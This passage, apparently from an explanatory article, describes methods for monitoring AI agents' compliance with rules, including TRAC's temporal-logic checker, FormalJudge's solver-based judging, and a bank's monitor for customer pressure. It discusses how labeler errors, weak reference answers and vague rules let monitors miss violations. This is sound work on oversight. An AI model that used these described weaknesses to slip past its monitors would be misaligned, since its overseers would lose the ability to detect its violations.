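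In TRAC, a labeler, which can be a language model, reads each step and decides which of a fixed list of statements are true. After each step, a program replaces the rule's temporal logic formula with one that states what the rest of the trace must still satisfy. If the formula becomes "true", the rule is satisfied. If it becomes "false", the agent has broken the rule, and TRAC can report the steps that led to the violation.

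In the greeting rule, for example, *warm* is true when the agent greets the customer warmly, and *other* is true when the agent says anything else. The rule is ¬*other* W *warm*, which means the agent may say nothing else before a warm greeting.

| Step | Event | Labels | What remains | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The customer asks about a card | neither | ¬*other* W *warm* | open |
| 2 | The agent writes "Good morning, how nice to hear from you!" | *warm* | true | satisfied |
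| 3 | The agent explains the card's fees | *other* | true | satisfied |

If the agent had opened with "Account number?", the labeler should have marked *other* but not *warm*, and the formula would have become false. The program checks the order without error. The language model only has to classify whether one short message is a warm greeting, and people can check a few hundred of these classifications in an afternoon.

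Alamdari and colleagues compared TRAC with language models that judged whole logs on their own. The logs came from agents delivering packages, cooking and taking measurements in simulated environments, under rules such as delivering one package before another. TRAC had the highest F1 in all three environments, and with small labelers it matched or beat the largest judges. Giving the judges the true labels for every step did not reliably improve their results, so their main difficulty was combining events over time, which TRAC does with a program.

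The comparison favors TRAC somewhat. The correct answers came from TRAC's own logic with perfect labels, so a judge that read the English rule differently from the formula was marked wrong, even if the English allowed that reading. The models were also from 2024 and 2025, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and newer ones may track events better.

Labelers still make mistakes. The six labelers were right 98% to 99% of the time on the measurement task but only 77% to 79% of the time on the deliveries, where using a larger model did not help. Even with 98% accuracy, if each step gets one label and errors are independent, only 36% of 50-step traces will have no wrong labels. A single false *approved* label near the beginning makes every later transfer appear permitted.

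Alamdari and colleagues also offer a version that restarts the formula after each "satisfied" or "violated", so that one mistake doesn't fix the verdict permanently. This version is wrong for the two rules here. After the warm greeting in step 2, the restarted formula would require another greeting, and the explanation of the fees would count as a violation. An approved transfer would also trigger an alarm if it came one step after its approval.

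TRAC can also intervene before a violation happens. It samples possible continuations of a run and, if a violation looks likely within the next three steps, reminds the agent of the rule or substitutes another action. For every combination of agent and environment, at least one intervention reduced violations.

*FormalJudge* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar division to safety, user requirements and deception. A language model breaks a request into simple questions about the trace and answers them, and a solver combines the answers. In one example, the solver detects that a hotel booking starts a day before the traveler's flight arrives. With Claude Opus 4.5 as the model, accuracy was 5 to 31 points higher than when the same model judged directly. But the reference answers came from a vote of three language models, including Claude Opus 4.5, so the experiment measures agreement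 with models rather than people. Zhou and colleagues attribute most of the remaining errors to the language model, either in splitting up the request or in reading facts from the trace.

For "do not pressure the customer", the formula is that *pressure* is never true, which leaves the program nothing to work out and the labeler with the whole original problem. Labeling each message separately can also increase errors. If the labeler wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, independently, it flags 18% of harmless conversations with 20 agent messages. It would also miss pressure that builds gradually unless it reads the earlier messages too.

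The bank could split pressure into narrower questions, such as whether the customer refused, whether the agent repeated the offer and whether the agent invented a deadline. This would work well for repeated offers, but no list of questions covers every appeal to guilt. Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that a formula for a vaguely described behavior may be hard to find. Splitting a judgement can help a little even without a formula. When Kumar and colleagues trained their model to rate six general traits of an essay, such as how clear its main claim was, along with the score, F1 on new rubrics rose from 0.353 to 0.403. Having the model also write an observation about each trait lowered F1 to 0.329.

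### Abstain, and label some target cases

A monitor can abstain on conversations it is likely to misjudge and pass them to a person. Ievtushenko and colleagues suggest using distance to decide which ones. Their classifier was right on 71.6% of the nearest three tenths of the functions and 53.4% of the farthest four tenths. Together with the overall accuracy of 61.4%, this implies about 62% for the functions in between. If the classifier abstained only on the farthest four tenths, its accuracy on the rest would be about 67%, five or six points above its overall accuracy, but people would have to judge 40% of the cases.

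That is a modest gain, and it would be even smaller when monitoring for pressure if all sales conversations are far from the training data. Abstaining when the trained monitor and the base model disagree might work better, since disagreement can vary between conversations, but it would not catch the mistakes they share.

Human labels on the target rule can improve the training, since a handful of target examples often changed the outcome in GENIES. A small labeled set is also enough to choose between monitors, though not to certify one. Suppose reviewers have confirmed 50 cases of pressure and the monitor misses ten. The miss rate in the sample is 20%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 10% to 34%. Comparing two monitors on the same cases takes fewer labels, because only the cases where they disagree matter. Suppose the trained monitor and the base model disagree on 12 of the 50, and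 the trained monitor is right on ten of those. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen only about 4% of the time. The bank would have to compare false alarms on harmless conversations in the same way, since a monitor that flags more conversations of every kind would also catch more of the confirmed cases.

The cases used for these comparisons have to be kept out of training. With 100 confirmed violations, the bank might train on 40 and hold out 60. That is just enough for the audit if the monitor catches all 60 and they are a random sample of real violations.
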